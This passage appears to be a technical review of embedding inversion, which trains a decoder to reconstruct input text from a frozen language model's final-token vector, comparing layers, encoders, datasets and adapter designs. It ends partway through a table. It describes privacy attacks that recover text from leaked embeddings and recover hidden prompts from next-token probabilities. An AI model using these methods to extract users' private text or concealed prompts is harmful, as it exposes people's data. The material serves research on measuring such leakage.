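# Recovering input text from a frozen language model's final-token embedding with a trained decoder

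## What it means to invert a frozen language model

Inverting a language model means recovering a text from the numbers the model computed while processing it. One form of inversion starts from a single list of numbers, which the model computes at the last word or word piece of its input. Researchers train a second neural network to reconstruct the text from this list, leaving the language model unchanged. They compare the reconstruction with the original to measure how much of the input the model's internal representation holds. This also helps them judge what a leaked representation would reveal, since applications send such lists to outside services, often on the assumption that numbers are safer to share than text.

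### From tokens to the final-token embedding

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) describes how the largest version of GPT-2 processes them. A table first turns each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers. The vector then passes through 48 layers, each of which adds something to it and outputs a new vector of the same length. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the same table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

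Within a layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text. GPT-2 is a causal model, meaning one trained to predict each next token from the tokens before it, so its attention moves information only forward, from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at the fifth token can depend on tokens one to five but not on later ones, because otherwise the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict. The first token's vector depends on the first token alone at every layer. Only the vector at the last token depends on the whole input. This vector is the final-token embedding, and unless stated otherwise, the term refers to the one from the last layer.

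*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) describes two common ways to get one vector for a whole sentence: taking the last hidden state or averaging the hidden states at all positions. Averaging suits models such as BERT, where attention runs in both directions and every position draws on the full text.

The final-token embedding of a causal model may not hold much of the text, because it is used to predict only one token. Badger (2026) argues in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* that this prediction normally takes only a handful of earlier tokens, and that the model has the entire input available at every step anyway, so training puts little pressure on any single vector to store all of it. Inversion is one way to test how far this argument holds.

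Freezing a language model means holding its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fixed while another network trains. The frozen model serves as the encoder, which turns a text into a vector. The other network, the decoder, learns to recover the text from that vector. The encoder must stay frozen because training it too would teach it to put more of the text into the vector. The experiment would then measure what the vector could hold after such training instead of what it holds now.

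### One passage through the whole procedure

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example. The input is the first 16 tokens of a Wikipedia disambiguation page, including the words "Rob James may refer to: Rob James (singer) (". The frozen encoder computes a vector for each token at every layer, but the experimenters keep only one, at the final opening bracket. The encoder computed that vector while predicting what follows the bracket, presumably a year of birth.

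The decoder has trained on several hundred thousand Wikipedia passages, each paired with its vector, but not on this passage. A small network called an adapter converts this passage's vector into a form that the decoder accepts as input, and the decoder then writes one token at a time. Its output includes "Mark Jones may refer to: Mark Jones (singer) (".

The decoder recovered the layout, the grammar and the profession, but it replaced the name with an ordinary English one. Zhao and colleagues score the word overlap between the two texts at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shared words being "may", "refer", "to" and "singer". Some of that overlap may not come from the vector. A decoder that has learned the format of disambiguation pages can produce "may refer to" given little more than a hint that the text is one.

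### The exact question

Inverting a frozen language model means training a decoder D to recover a text x of n tokens from its final-token embedding e = E(x), where E is the frozen encoder. The experimenter runs a large collection of texts through E and trains D on the resulting pairs of vector and text, so that D(e) comes as close to x as possible. D is then tested on new texts by measuring how much of x appears in D(e). At test time D receives only e, not the text or the hidden states at earlier tokens. Its training usually provides some information about the length of x, though, because experimenters tend to train a decoder for inputs of one fixed length. The training texts also need to resemble the test texts. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) explicitly assumes that the attacker has an auxiliary dataset with a distribution similar to that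 of the texts under attack.

The question is about a quantity because whether a model is invertible has no single answer. Li and colleagues regard an exact inverse as impossible for the sentence embeddings they study, because averaging hidden states can send different texts to the same vector. Badger distinguishes three senses of "invertible". In the strict mathematical sense, every possible output must correspond to exactly one input, and standard language models are not invertible. Over a finite collection of texts, a model is invertible if different texts give different vectors, which Badger considers almost guaranteed in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues have a theorem that different inputs give different hidden states in causal transformers.

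But a unique vector is of little use to someone who cannot recover the text from it. Song and Raghunathan mention running every possible text through the encoder until one produces the right vector, but 16 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can form about 10^75 texts, which is too many to try. In Badger's third sense, a model is invertible if someone can find and run an inverse with a reasonable amount of compute, which Badger sets at about 24 hours on one H100, a processor for training AI models. Under this definition, the result depends on the decoder and its training compute as well as on the vector, so a poor reconstruction may mean that the information is missing or that this decoder failed to extract it.

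### Probes, lenses, autoencoders and training-data extraction

Four other techniques are easily confused with inversion. The most similar is probing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a classifier that takes a model's hidden states and predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. As in inversion, the model's weights stay fixed while a separate network learns. However, a probe predicts only a property the researcher chose in advance, and it needs labelled examples, which a teaching chapter from the Bau Lab lists as a drawback. An inversion decoder needs no added labels because it is trained to reproduce the input text itself.

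Inversion shares two weaknesses with probing. Belinkov reviews experiments by Hewitt and Liang in which probes reached high accuracy on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only memorise. High accuracy can therefore reflect the probe more than the model. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the property the probe predicts. The first weakness is probably greater for inversion, because a decoder built from a large language model already contains a great deal of knowledge about text.

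The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, requires no training. It applies the model's own final step to a hidden state from the middle of the model, which yields a guess at the next token as of that layer. Inversion instead aims to recover the tokens already processed. One of nostalgebraist's examples shows why the lens cannot replace a trained decoder. In a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", so information about the word must have survived somewhere in the model. Yet at the position where GPT-2 makes that prediction, "plasma" is the lens's top guess only in the very last layers.

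An autoencoder looks almost identical to an inversion setup. In both, an encoder turns text into a vector and a decoder rebuilds the text. But an autoencoder's encoder and decoder train together, so the encoder learns to produce vectors that are easy to decode, which makes reconstruction far easier. SONAR, a system from Meta that the *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* identifies as the best available, compresses a passage into 1,024 numbers and returns a close paraphrase. Badger's best autoencoder gets about 92% of tokens right on 512-token texts. These results show what a vector of that size can hold, but they don't measure what an ordinary language model puts in one.

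AUTOBOT, another system in the same review, is a borderline case. It starts from a frozen language model but trains an extra component to combine the hidden states into one vector. Because training shapes this vector to suit reconstruction, AUTOBOT belongs with the autoencoders. Vec2Text, also in the review, counts as inversion in the sense used here because it rebuilds text from the embeddings of an encoder it cannot alter.

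Security researchers already use the term *model inversion* for something else. Song and Raghunathan describe it as reconstructing an input from a classifier and a class label, and the result is often a typical member of the training data, such as an averaged female face from a gender classifier. Model inversion therefore reveals information about the training data, whereas embedding inversion recovers the particular text someone ran through the model, which may never have been in any training set.

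### A short history

Work on inversion began with images. By 2016, computer vision researchers had shown that they could approximately reconstruct a picture from an image classifier's outputs. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan applied the idea to sentence embeddings, aiming to recover the set of words in a sentence but not their order.

Later work kept the form of their attack. They ran 200,000 sentences from a collection of books through an encoder, trained a network to predict each sentence's set of words from its vector, and tested it on 100,000 other sentences. One version of the network made a separate yes-or-no decision for each word in the vocabulary. On BERT embeddings, 90% of the words it predicted were correct, but it found only 37% of the words in the sentence. Another version predicted words one at a time, taking into account those it had already predicted. It found 59% of the words,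 and 60% of its predictions were correct. Across encoders, they reported recovering 50% to 70% of the input words. Training on Wikipedia instead of books lowered the results by only a few points, so an attacker would not need training text from exactly the same source.

Li and colleagues objected in 2023 that a set of words reveals less about a sentence than these figures suggest, because {Alice, likes, Bob} fits both "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice". When they ran both earlier methods on two new datasets, the methods returned mostly words like "the" and "to", and they recovered fewer than 3% of named entities such as people and places. Their alternative, the generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA), trains a GPT-2 to write the whole sentence in order. The decoder receives the sentence embedding in place of the first token's vector and continues from there.

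GEIA recovered around 40% of named entities in chat messages averaging 12 words, and around 15% in sentences from Wikipedia-based questions and answers, which contain far more names. The failures resemble the Rob James example. Given a question about the population of Fresno, the decoder usually produced a question about a city's population in 2010, but got the city wrong in seven cases out of ten.

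Because the output is so fluent, the decoder might just be making up likely sentences. Li and colleagues checked this by training another GPT-2 on the same chat data. They gave it the first token of each message and the preceding conversation, but no embedding. Its word overlap with the true message was 0.23, against 0.60 to 0.72 for GEIA, so most of the recovered wording depended on the embedding. A later study of the same attack, *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025), applies a similar check to individual words, comparing the probability the decoder gives to the original word with and without the embedding.

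Li and colleagues attacked only models built to produce sentence embeddings. Song and Raghunathan also attacked BERT and a variant of it, general-purpose language models whose hidden states they averaged. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) turned to causal models and coined the term "language model inversion" for recovering a prompt from next-token probabilities. They had in mind commercial services that hide part of the prompt from the user. Their decoder, which first converts the long list of probabilities into a sequence of shorter vectors, recovered 27% of prompts to Llama-2 7B exactly. The model computes those probabilities from the final-token embedding alone, so the embedding must contain any information about the prompt that the probabilities do. However, the prompts were at most 64 tokens long and came from collections of instructions much like those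 used to train the decoder. On two sets of prompts from other sources, exact recovery fell to about 10% and 6%.

Two recent studies apply a trained decoder to a hidden state at the final token. *Rep2Text* (Zhao et al., November 2025) uses the vector from whichever layer works best, often one near the middle of the model, and recovers about half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages. Badger's paper (February 2026) uses the last layer and a decoder that predicts all tokens at once, and for causal models it reports recovering about 5% of tokens from 512-token web texts. The studies differ in decoder, data and scoring, but input length accounts for much of the gap, since Badger's method recovers 35% to 40% of tokens from existing pretrained models when the input is 16 tokens long.

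## Choosing the model, the layer and the texts

Before training a decoder, an experimenter picks a language model to invert, one vector inside it and a collection of texts. These choices can greatly affect how well the decoder recovers the text. In one model that Zhao and colleagues inverted, reading a late layer instead of an early one raised word overlap from 0.45 to 0.64, with the same decoder and the same kind of text.

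### The position

In a causal model, only the last token's vector depends on the whole text, so a decoder that reads the vector at position 12 of a 16-token text can only guess the last four tokens.

Recovering text is far easier from the hidden states at every position than from the last one alone. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token web prompts exactly from GPT-2's last-layer hidden states, without training a decoder. This works because the text can be recovered one token at a time, as in the algorithm from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). The algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces the first vector. The second vector then depends on only one unknown token, and so on through the text. For 16 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, that means at most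 about 800,000 candidates instead of 10^75. With only the last vector, all 16 tokens are unknown at once, so the search can't be done one token at a time.

The token the text ends on also matters. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) merged a single token's hidden states from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the model to rebuild the preceding text from it. In several model families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation marks and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns.

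Texts that end in a name may be especially hard to recover. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify the token at a given position and the ones just before it. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, which did not happen at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens while forming a representation of the whole name. A linear probe can miss information that a larger decoder would find, so the tokens may still be recoverable. Even so, this effect alone may make complete sentences ending in full stops score better than passages cut off at arbitrary points, some of which will end in names.

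In BERT, every position draws on the full text, so the last one has no access to information that the others lack. BERT is trained to predict hidden tokens, each from the vector at its own position, which might fill that vector with information about a single token. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) reports signs of this in small models trained with BERT's objective, where information about a position's own token fell in the lower layers and rose again in the top two.

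Badger uses the last position of BERT's last layer, as it does with causal models, and recovers a similar share of tokens from 16-token web texts (40%, against 35% and 36% for small Llama and Qwen models). The last position therefore works for BERT, though another position or an average might recover more tokens.

### The layer

Zhao and colleagues compared layers in four causal models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, and Google's Gemma-7B. The number before the "B" is the approximate number of weights in billions. For each layer, they trained a new adapter on 16-token Wikipedia passages, with a frozen Llama-3.1-8B as the decoder. The scores below are ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1. The columns match layers by relative depth because two of the models have 32 layers and two have 28.

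| Encoder | 15% deep | 32% | 47% | 63% | 78% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Llama-3.1-8B scores highest at layers 10 and 15, and its score falls to 0.40 by layer 30. Mistral scores highest at layer 15, and Gemma at layer 26 of 28, the deepest layer tested.

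Differences of 0.01 in this table could easily be noise. Scores for individual passages have a standard deviation of about 0.24, so an average over the 1,000 test passages has a standard error just under 0.01, before counting any variation between training runs. The drop from 0.48 to 0.40 is far too large to be explained by this sampling error. Zhao and colleagues pick each model's best layer and report its score from the same sweep, which slightly inflates that score. Scoring the chosen layer on fresh passages would remove the bias.

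Reconstructions from later layers lose more of the wording than of the subject matter. For Llama-3.1-8B, a language model judged how well the reconstructions kept the sentence structure and topic of the original text. Between layer 10 and layer 30, the rating for sentence structure fell from 0.66 to 0.53, while the rating for topic fell only from 0.91 to 0.88.

The sweep stops two layers before the end of every model, so none of these scores is for the last-layer vector that Badger uses. This matters most for Gemma. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) measured how far apart Gemma-3-1B, a later and smaller model, places texts from different linguistic categories. The distance peaked at layer 25 and collapsed at the final layer, so Gemma-7B's high score at layer 26 might also drop by layer 28.

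### Do late layers discard the input?

The usual explanation for a late decline is that the last layers replace information about the input with information about the next token. Voita and colleagues found that in a small model trained to predict the next token, information about the current token shrank from layer to layer while information about the next one grew.

Later work on other tasks also favours middle layers. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors from each layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. An intermediate layer nearly always beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and they suggest that the last layer is too specialised for its training objective. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that an image generator worked better with Mistral-7B's layer 15 than with its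 last layer. Layer 15 is also Mistral's best layer for inversion.

The two Llama models and Mistral fit this explanation, but Gemma doesn't. Gemma was also trained to predict the next token, yet its layer 26, two layers before it makes that prediction, gives the best reconstructions in the whole sweep. Next-token training alone therefore can't be enough to make the input unreadable in late layers.

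The explanation is also wrong if it means that the model as a whole loses the input. Nikolaou and colleagues ran their algorithm on different layers of GPT-2, using the vectors at all positions, and the deepest layers took only slightly longer to invert than the first. But the amount a decoder can read at one position varies with depth, and it can rise as well as fall. It can rise because attention brings in information from other positions, even though all the vectors of a layer together can't hold more information about the input than those of the layer below, from which the model computes them.

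So Gemma's late rise is possible, but it is unclear why the other three models don't show it. A larger vector doesn't explain the difference, because Gemma-7B's hidden states have 3,072 numbers, according to *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024). Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096, and Llama-3.2-3B, which has the lowest late-layer score, has as many as Gemma.

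It is also doubtful that Gemma models in general keep their input readable until the late layers. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* found that a linear probe on Gemma-3-1B identified linguistic categories best at the input layer and did no better than chance at the last layer. On Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's accuracy rose until the middle layers and then held steady. Both patterns are the opposite of the inversion results for larger models in the same families, although a probe for a few categories measures something different from a text decoder.

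Gemma models also don't seem to organise texts unusually. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models, including Gemma models, on about 2,000 web texts. For each text and layer, they found the ten other texts with the most similar last-token vectors. Layers at the same relative depth tended to give the same neighbours, even in models from different companies. This makes the exception harder to explain, although two models could have the same neighbours for each text while one retains more of the wording.

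The remaining possible cause is the experimental set-up. Language models often receive a special token that marks the beginning of the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma models predict text less well without this token, and that a few extremely large values in Gemma-7B's hidden states appear only when it is present. Repeating the sweep with and without the token, and extending it to layers 27 and 28, would show whether the exception is real. Until then, the late decline is best treated as a tendency seen in three models, two of them from the same family.

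### The model

Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama-3.1-8B decoder recovered text better from Gemma and Mistral vectors than from Llama vectors. With each encoder at its best layer, the decoder scored 0.64 on Gemma-7B and 0.55 on Mistral-7B, but only 0.48 on Llama-3.1-8B itself and 0.46 on Llama-3.2-3B. One likely reason is that a shared model family helps the adapter little, because in every case it has to translate a hidden state from deep inside the encoder into input for the decoder.

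The ranking of encoders depends on the layer and the measure. At layer 10 Gemma scores 0.51 and Mistral 0.52, so Gemma's lead comes entirely from its late layers. Gemma is the easiest of the four encoders to invert only if the aim is to recover exact words. Even at layer 26, its reconstructions score lower than Mistral's on names and their attributes (0.64 against 0.75) and on topic (0.86 against 0.92).

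Sixteen tokens also cover different amounts of text in different models. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the Llama 3 models about 128,000 and Gemma about 256,000, and a token from a larger vocabulary covers more text on average. If each encoder's own tokens set the length, Mistral gets the shortest passages and Gemma the longest. That could explain part of Mistral's lead over the Llama models, but it makes Gemma's score more impressive. A fairer comparison would cut the texts by words or characters, so that every encoder gets the same passages.

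An experimenter can also train the encoder from scratch, which gives full control over what it has seen. Badger first did this with small models trained on FineWeb-edu, a filtered collection of web pages, and measured inversion on held-out pages from that collection. Badger then moved to ready-made models trained with far more data and computing power. These are closer to what people use, but outsiders usually can't check their training data.

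### The texts

The length and variety of the texts both have a large effect on recovery, so choosing them after seeing the scores would amount to choosing the result. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) tested Vec2Text on datasets it had not trained on, using BLEU, which measures overlap in words and short phrases from 0 to 100. Vec2Text scored 96 on Quora questions of about 16 tokens and 18 on scientific documents of about 125 tokens. Length doesn't explain all of the variation, since it scored 33 and 47 on two sets of Wikipedia text that both averaged 95 tokens.

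Changing the input length can also change the training. Badger trains the decoder on the same number of tokens per step at every length, so each step uses 2,048 texts for 16-token inputs but only 64 for 512-token inputs. The decoder for long inputs therefore learns from far fewer vectors.

Variety matters because predictable text is easy to guess, as with the disambiguation page about Rob James. Several other Wikipedia passages that Zhao and colleagues print also follow a standard form, such as a name, a date of birth and a profession. To test on less familiar text, they used medical notes that another language model had condensed into single sentences. Its instructions required every sentence to include a name, a date of birth, a gender and key symptoms, so these sentences probably vary less than real notes.

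If the language model used as a decoder saw a test passage during pretraining, it may be able to complete the passage from memory after a small hint. This is a likely problem with Wikipedia passages, because most language models train on Wikipedia.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) show a good way to check this in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They compared old books that the models had probably seen, fan fiction posted after October 2024, and random sequences of words. For each text, they searched for an input vector that would make a frozen model reproduce it. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens of either the books or the fan fiction, so earlier exposure seemed to give no advantage. The limit for random words was 792 tokens, which shows how much the predictability of ordinary language helps. They optimised each vector to reproduce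 its text, so memory might still matter more when a decoder works from an ordinary embedding. Comparing the same three kinds of text would test that.

The test texts must also be absent from the decoder's training set, and a random split doesn't guarantee this. Web pages repeat the same notices and scripts, and in one of Wolfram and Schein's examples many of the neighbouring texts ended with some form of request to follow someone on Twitter. Wikipedia has thousands of articles that share a template. Among several hundred thousand passages of 16 tokens, some will be identical or nearly so. Splitting by article or website instead of by passage removes part of the overlap. Searching the training set for long runs of words from each test passage catches more, and reporting scores with and without the matches shows how much they affect the result.

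### The choices side by side

| Choice | What speaks for it | What it prevents one from concluding |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of a causal model | The only vector that depends on the whole text | How much the model holds across all positions |
| Last token of BERT | Same procedure as for causal models | That no other position or average would give more |
| Last layer | Directly determines the next-token prediction | How readable the text was in earlier layers |
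| Best layer from a sweep | Highest recovery | What the last layer reveals |
| Ready-made encoder | Close to the models people use | That the encoder never saw the test texts |
| Short Wikipedia passages | Cheap to train on, with errors that are easy to inspect | How much comes back from long or varied texts |
| Long, varied web texts | A harder test on less predictable material | That short inputs are safe from inversion |
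| Random words | The decoder can't guess them from context | What the model retains from ordinary language |

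## Building a decoder that turns one vector into a text

The experimenter has one vector for each text, but networks built for language take a sequence of vectors, one per token, and return one prediction per position. A decoder that predicts 16 tokens at once therefore needs 16 input vectors, which the experimenter has to make from one. The method matters a great deal, because a poor one can make it look as if the vector holds no information about the text when it does.

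### Repeating the vector

The simplest method feeds the decoder a copy of the embedding e at every position. In a transformer this goes wrong because of how attention works. At each position i, attention multiplies the input xᵢ by three matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. All positions share the same matrices. The output at position i is an average of the values, weighted by how well the query at i matches each key (leaving out a scaling constant):

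outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

If every xᵢ equals e, all the queries are equal, and so are the keys and the values. Each of the n positions gets an attention weight of 1/n, and the average of n identical values is that same value. The rest of the layer processes each position separately with the same weights, so the next layer also receives n identical vectors. The decoder therefore makes the same prediction at every position.

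Badger and Neligeorge (2025) make this argument in *Know Your Limits*, but note that real transformers encode the position of each token, so the copies don't stay identical. They suspect that the encoding doesn't make the copies different enough. The problem may be worse, because their decoders use rotary encoding. In its standard form, this rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position but leaves the values alone. The weights aᵢⱼ then vary between positions but still sum to one, so averaging identical values gives the same result at every position, however long the decoder trains. Adding a different position vector to each copy would solve this, because the values would then differ too.

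A masked mixer doesn't have this problem. *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (Badger, 2024) introduced this architecture, which replaces attention with a table of learned weights wᵢⱼ that stay the same for every text. A mask sets the weights for later positions to zero, so position i receives wᵢ₁x₁ + … + wᵢᵢxᵢ. When every input is e, position i receives e multiplied by the sum of the weights in row i. These sums can differ, so the copies become different in the first layer.

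The experiments in *Language Mixers IV*, a page on Badger's website, fit this explanation. They compare autoencoders that combine the two architectures. With repeated vectors, a mixer encoder with a transformer decoder trained worse than a transformer encoder with a mixer decoder, which indicates that the problem is in the decoder.

### Unrolling the vector

Unrolling means making a sequence of different vectors, or pseudo-tokens, out of one. Morris and colleagues did this in their work on recovering prompts from next-token probabilities. Llama-2 produces a list v of 32,000 probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary, but their decoder takes vectors of 768 numbers. They expected that squeezing the whole list into one such vector would lose information. Instead, they took logarithms, cut the list into 42 pieces of 768 numbers (filling up the last piece with zeros), and passed each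 piece through its own small network:

cᵢ = MLPᵢ(piece i of log v), for i = 1 to 42

The number of pseudo-tokens here depends only on the vocabulary size and decoder width, so a three-word prompt and a 60-word prompt both become 42 vectors.

Separate pieces work less well for a final-token embedding, which is much shorter. Cutting 512 numbers into 512 pieces would leave one number for each position. Badger and Neligeorge let the pieces overlap instead. A window of s numbers slides along the embedding, moving one number at each position, and one matrix W and one offset b turn the contents of every window into a pseudo-token:

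xᵢ = W·(eᵢ, eᵢ₊₁, …, eᵢ₊ₛ₋₁) + b

When the window runs past the end of the embedding, it continues from the start. *Language Mixers IV* illustrates this with an embedding of six numbers, a window of four and a text of four tokens:

| Position | Numbers in the window |
|---|---|
| 1 | e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄ |
| 2 | e₂, e₃, e₄, e₅ |
| 3 | e₃, e₄, e₅, e₆ |
| 4 | e₄, e₅, e₆, e₁ |

Only the window at position 4 wraps around. Neighbouring windows share three of their four numbers, but their pseudo-tokens still differ because W multiplies each number by a different column depending on its place in the window. For example, W multiplies e₂ by its second column at position 1 and by its first column at position 2. Six numbers give six different windows, so a seventh position would repeat the first. If the text has more tokens than the embedding has numbers, an extra projection can enlarge the embedding first.

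The code on that page miscalculates the number of wrapped entries because it subtracts the length of the text instead of the length of the embedding. This does no harm in the tests with 512 tokens and 512-number embeddings, where the two lengths are equal, but it could affect anyone who reuses the code with unequal lengths.

Sharing W across positions keeps the number of weights small. Badger and Neligeorge use a window half as long as the embedding, so for an embedding of 512 numbers, W has about 131,000 weights, regardless of text length. Giving each of 512 positions its own full matrix would take 134 million. In their tests on 512-token web texts, replacing repeated vectors with unrolled ones greatly improved the training of transformer autoencoders. Unrolling helped mixers less. At a width of 512, the best mixers trained better on repeated vectors, but this advantage disappeared at a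 width of 1,024.

On short texts, a window that moves one number at a time may miss part of the embedding. Over n positions, a window of s numbers covers n + s − 1 numbers. BERT-large embeddings have 1,024 numbers, so on a 16-token text a window of half that length (512) would cover 527 of them, and the other 497 would never reach the decoder. Badger uses sliding-window unrolling to invert BERT-large and other ready-made models, but doesn't give the window's length or step. If both are the same as in the earlier work, the recovery reported for 16-token texts comes from about half of each BERT embedding and may be too low. Moving the window in larger steps would avoid this.

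### The Rep2Text adapter

Zhao and colleagues want an existing language model to read the embedding, so their pseudo-tokens have to resemble the token vectors that this model normally receives. They took the idea from LLaVA, a system that converts images into vectors a language model can read alongside words. Their adapter makes k pseudo-tokens in three steps:

h = GELU(A·norm(e) + a)

(u₁, …, uₖ) = B·h + b

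xᵢ = norm(S·e + gᵢuᵢ)

In the first step, norm rescales the embedding, A maps it to a hidden layer, and GELU keeps large positive numbers while pushing negative ones towards zero. Without GELU, the two layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication. In the second step, B produces one list of numbers, which the adapter cuts into k pieces, each the width of the decoder.

The third step is a gated skip connection, which adds the original embedding to every piece so that information lost in the hidden layer still reaches the decoder. S leaves the embedding unchanged if the encoder and decoder have the same width, and is a learned matrix otherwise. The gate gᵢ is a single learned number that sets how far pseudo-token i departs from the embedding. If every gate were zero, the adapter would repeat the same vector. That would do less damage here than in Badger's set-up, because this decoder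 writes one token at a time and can use the tokens already written to track its position in the text.

The pseudo-tokens go into the decoder where token vectors normally do, ahead of a written prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B as both encoder and decoder and k set to 16, the adapter has about 143 million weights, under 2% as many as the decoder. In most of the experiments, training changes only the adapter's weights.

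### All tokens at once or one at a time

Badger's decoder is parallel. It predicts every token in a single pass and never sees any text, only the pseudo-tokens. The decoders of Zhao and colleagues and of Morris and colleagues are autoregressive, so each new token depends on the embedding and on the tokens already written. For a text x₁, …, xₙ, the two kinds of decoder assign these probabilities:

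Parallel: p(x₁ | e) · p(x₂ | e) · … · p(xₙ | e)

Autoregressive: p(x₁ | e) · p(x₂ | e, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | e, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose an embedding shows that a text names a large American city, but not whether the city is New York or Los Angeles. A parallel decoder gives "New" and "Los" equal probability at one position, and "York" and "Angeles" equal probability at the next. It may well output "New Angeles", because it picks each word independently. An autoregressive decoder that has written "New" will continue with "York". It has a one in two chance of getting both words right, and its text is fluent even when both are wrong.

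Both kinds of decoder can produce correct tokens without getting them from the embedding. A parallel decoder learns which tokens are common in its training texts, which tend to come near the start, and which go with a topic it can identify from the embedding. An autoregressive decoder can also use what it has learned about how sentences continue, including facts if it is a pretrained language model. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, their system almost perfectly reconstructed a 32-token passage giving the voice actor Phil LaMarr's date of birth and professions. Once the decoder had written the name, it may have produced the date from what it learned in training rather than from the embedding.

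Badger gives a rough idea of how much the earlier tokens help. Without an embedding, a small model given the true earlier tokens predicts the next token correctly about 42% of the time on web text, while a parallel decoder gets almost no tokens right. In actual use, an autoregressive decoder is given its own earlier output, including any mistakes, so the 42% baseline doesn't apply. When Zhao and colleagues trained their system on embeddings paired with unrelated texts, its word overlap with the target text was 0.09, compared with 0.48 when they used the correct pairs.

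That control limits how much the decoder can guess without information from the embedding. It is less useful for measuring how much the decoder can guess from a little of that information. With text as formulaic as the Rob James page, an autoregressive decoder can therefore make an embedding seem to contain more information than it does. A parallel decoder may instead fail to turn partial information into correct tokens, which makes the embedding seem to contain less. Scores from the two kinds of decoder therefore aren't directly comparable.

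Autoregressive decoders also don't strictly need unrolling, since the earlier tokens already make the input different at each position. Badger and Neligeorge tried three ways of giving an embedding to a decoder that also reads the earlier tokens. They placed it in front of the text as an extra token, attached it to every token's vector, or combined it with those vectors by a projection. Transformers trained about equally well with all three. But the encoder wasn't frozen, so the result may not carry over to inversion.

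### How many pseudo-tokens, and how large a decoder?

Zhao and colleagues varied the parts of their system one at a time, including the number of pseudo-tokens. For 16-token passages and embeddings from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, they tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Recovery of both wording and meaning improved up to 16 pseudo-tokens and got worse at 32. They suggest that extra pseudo-tokens add redundant or noisy information, and in their other experiments they set the number of pseudo-tokens to the length of the text. They ran this test at only one text length, so it's unclear whether the best number depends on the length or whether 16 happens to suit this adapter.

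Matching k to the text length also makes the adapter larger. With Llama-3.2-3B as encoder and decoder, the matrix B has about 75 million weights for 16-token texts and 1.2 billion for 256-token texts, more than a third as many as the decoder has. Recovery could therefore fall on long texts partly because the much larger adapter is harder to train. Badger's shared window avoids this but gives the decoder cruder inputs.

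The width of the adapter's hidden layer matters little. When Zhao and colleagues widened it from half to eight times the width of the embedding, word overlap improved slightly and the scores for meaning barely changed. This may be because the skip connection passes the whole embedding to the decoder however narrow the hidden layer is.

Training the decoder as well as the adapter brings a modest gain. Zhao and colleagues did this with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. ROUGE-1 rose by 0.03, and ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, rose by 0.05. These gains may overstate LoRA's contribution, because the adapter also kept training, and the tuned version saw 960,000 passages beyond the 640,000 already used to train the adapter. In a separate test without LoRA, doubling the data from 320,000 to 640,000 passages also raised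 word overlap by about 0.03. A fair comparison would train the adapter alone on the same extra passages.

One experiment tested the effect of decoder size by inverting the same layer-10 embeddings from Mistral-7B with five frozen language models. A language model assigned the last two scores.

| Decoder | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Names and attributes | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
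| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
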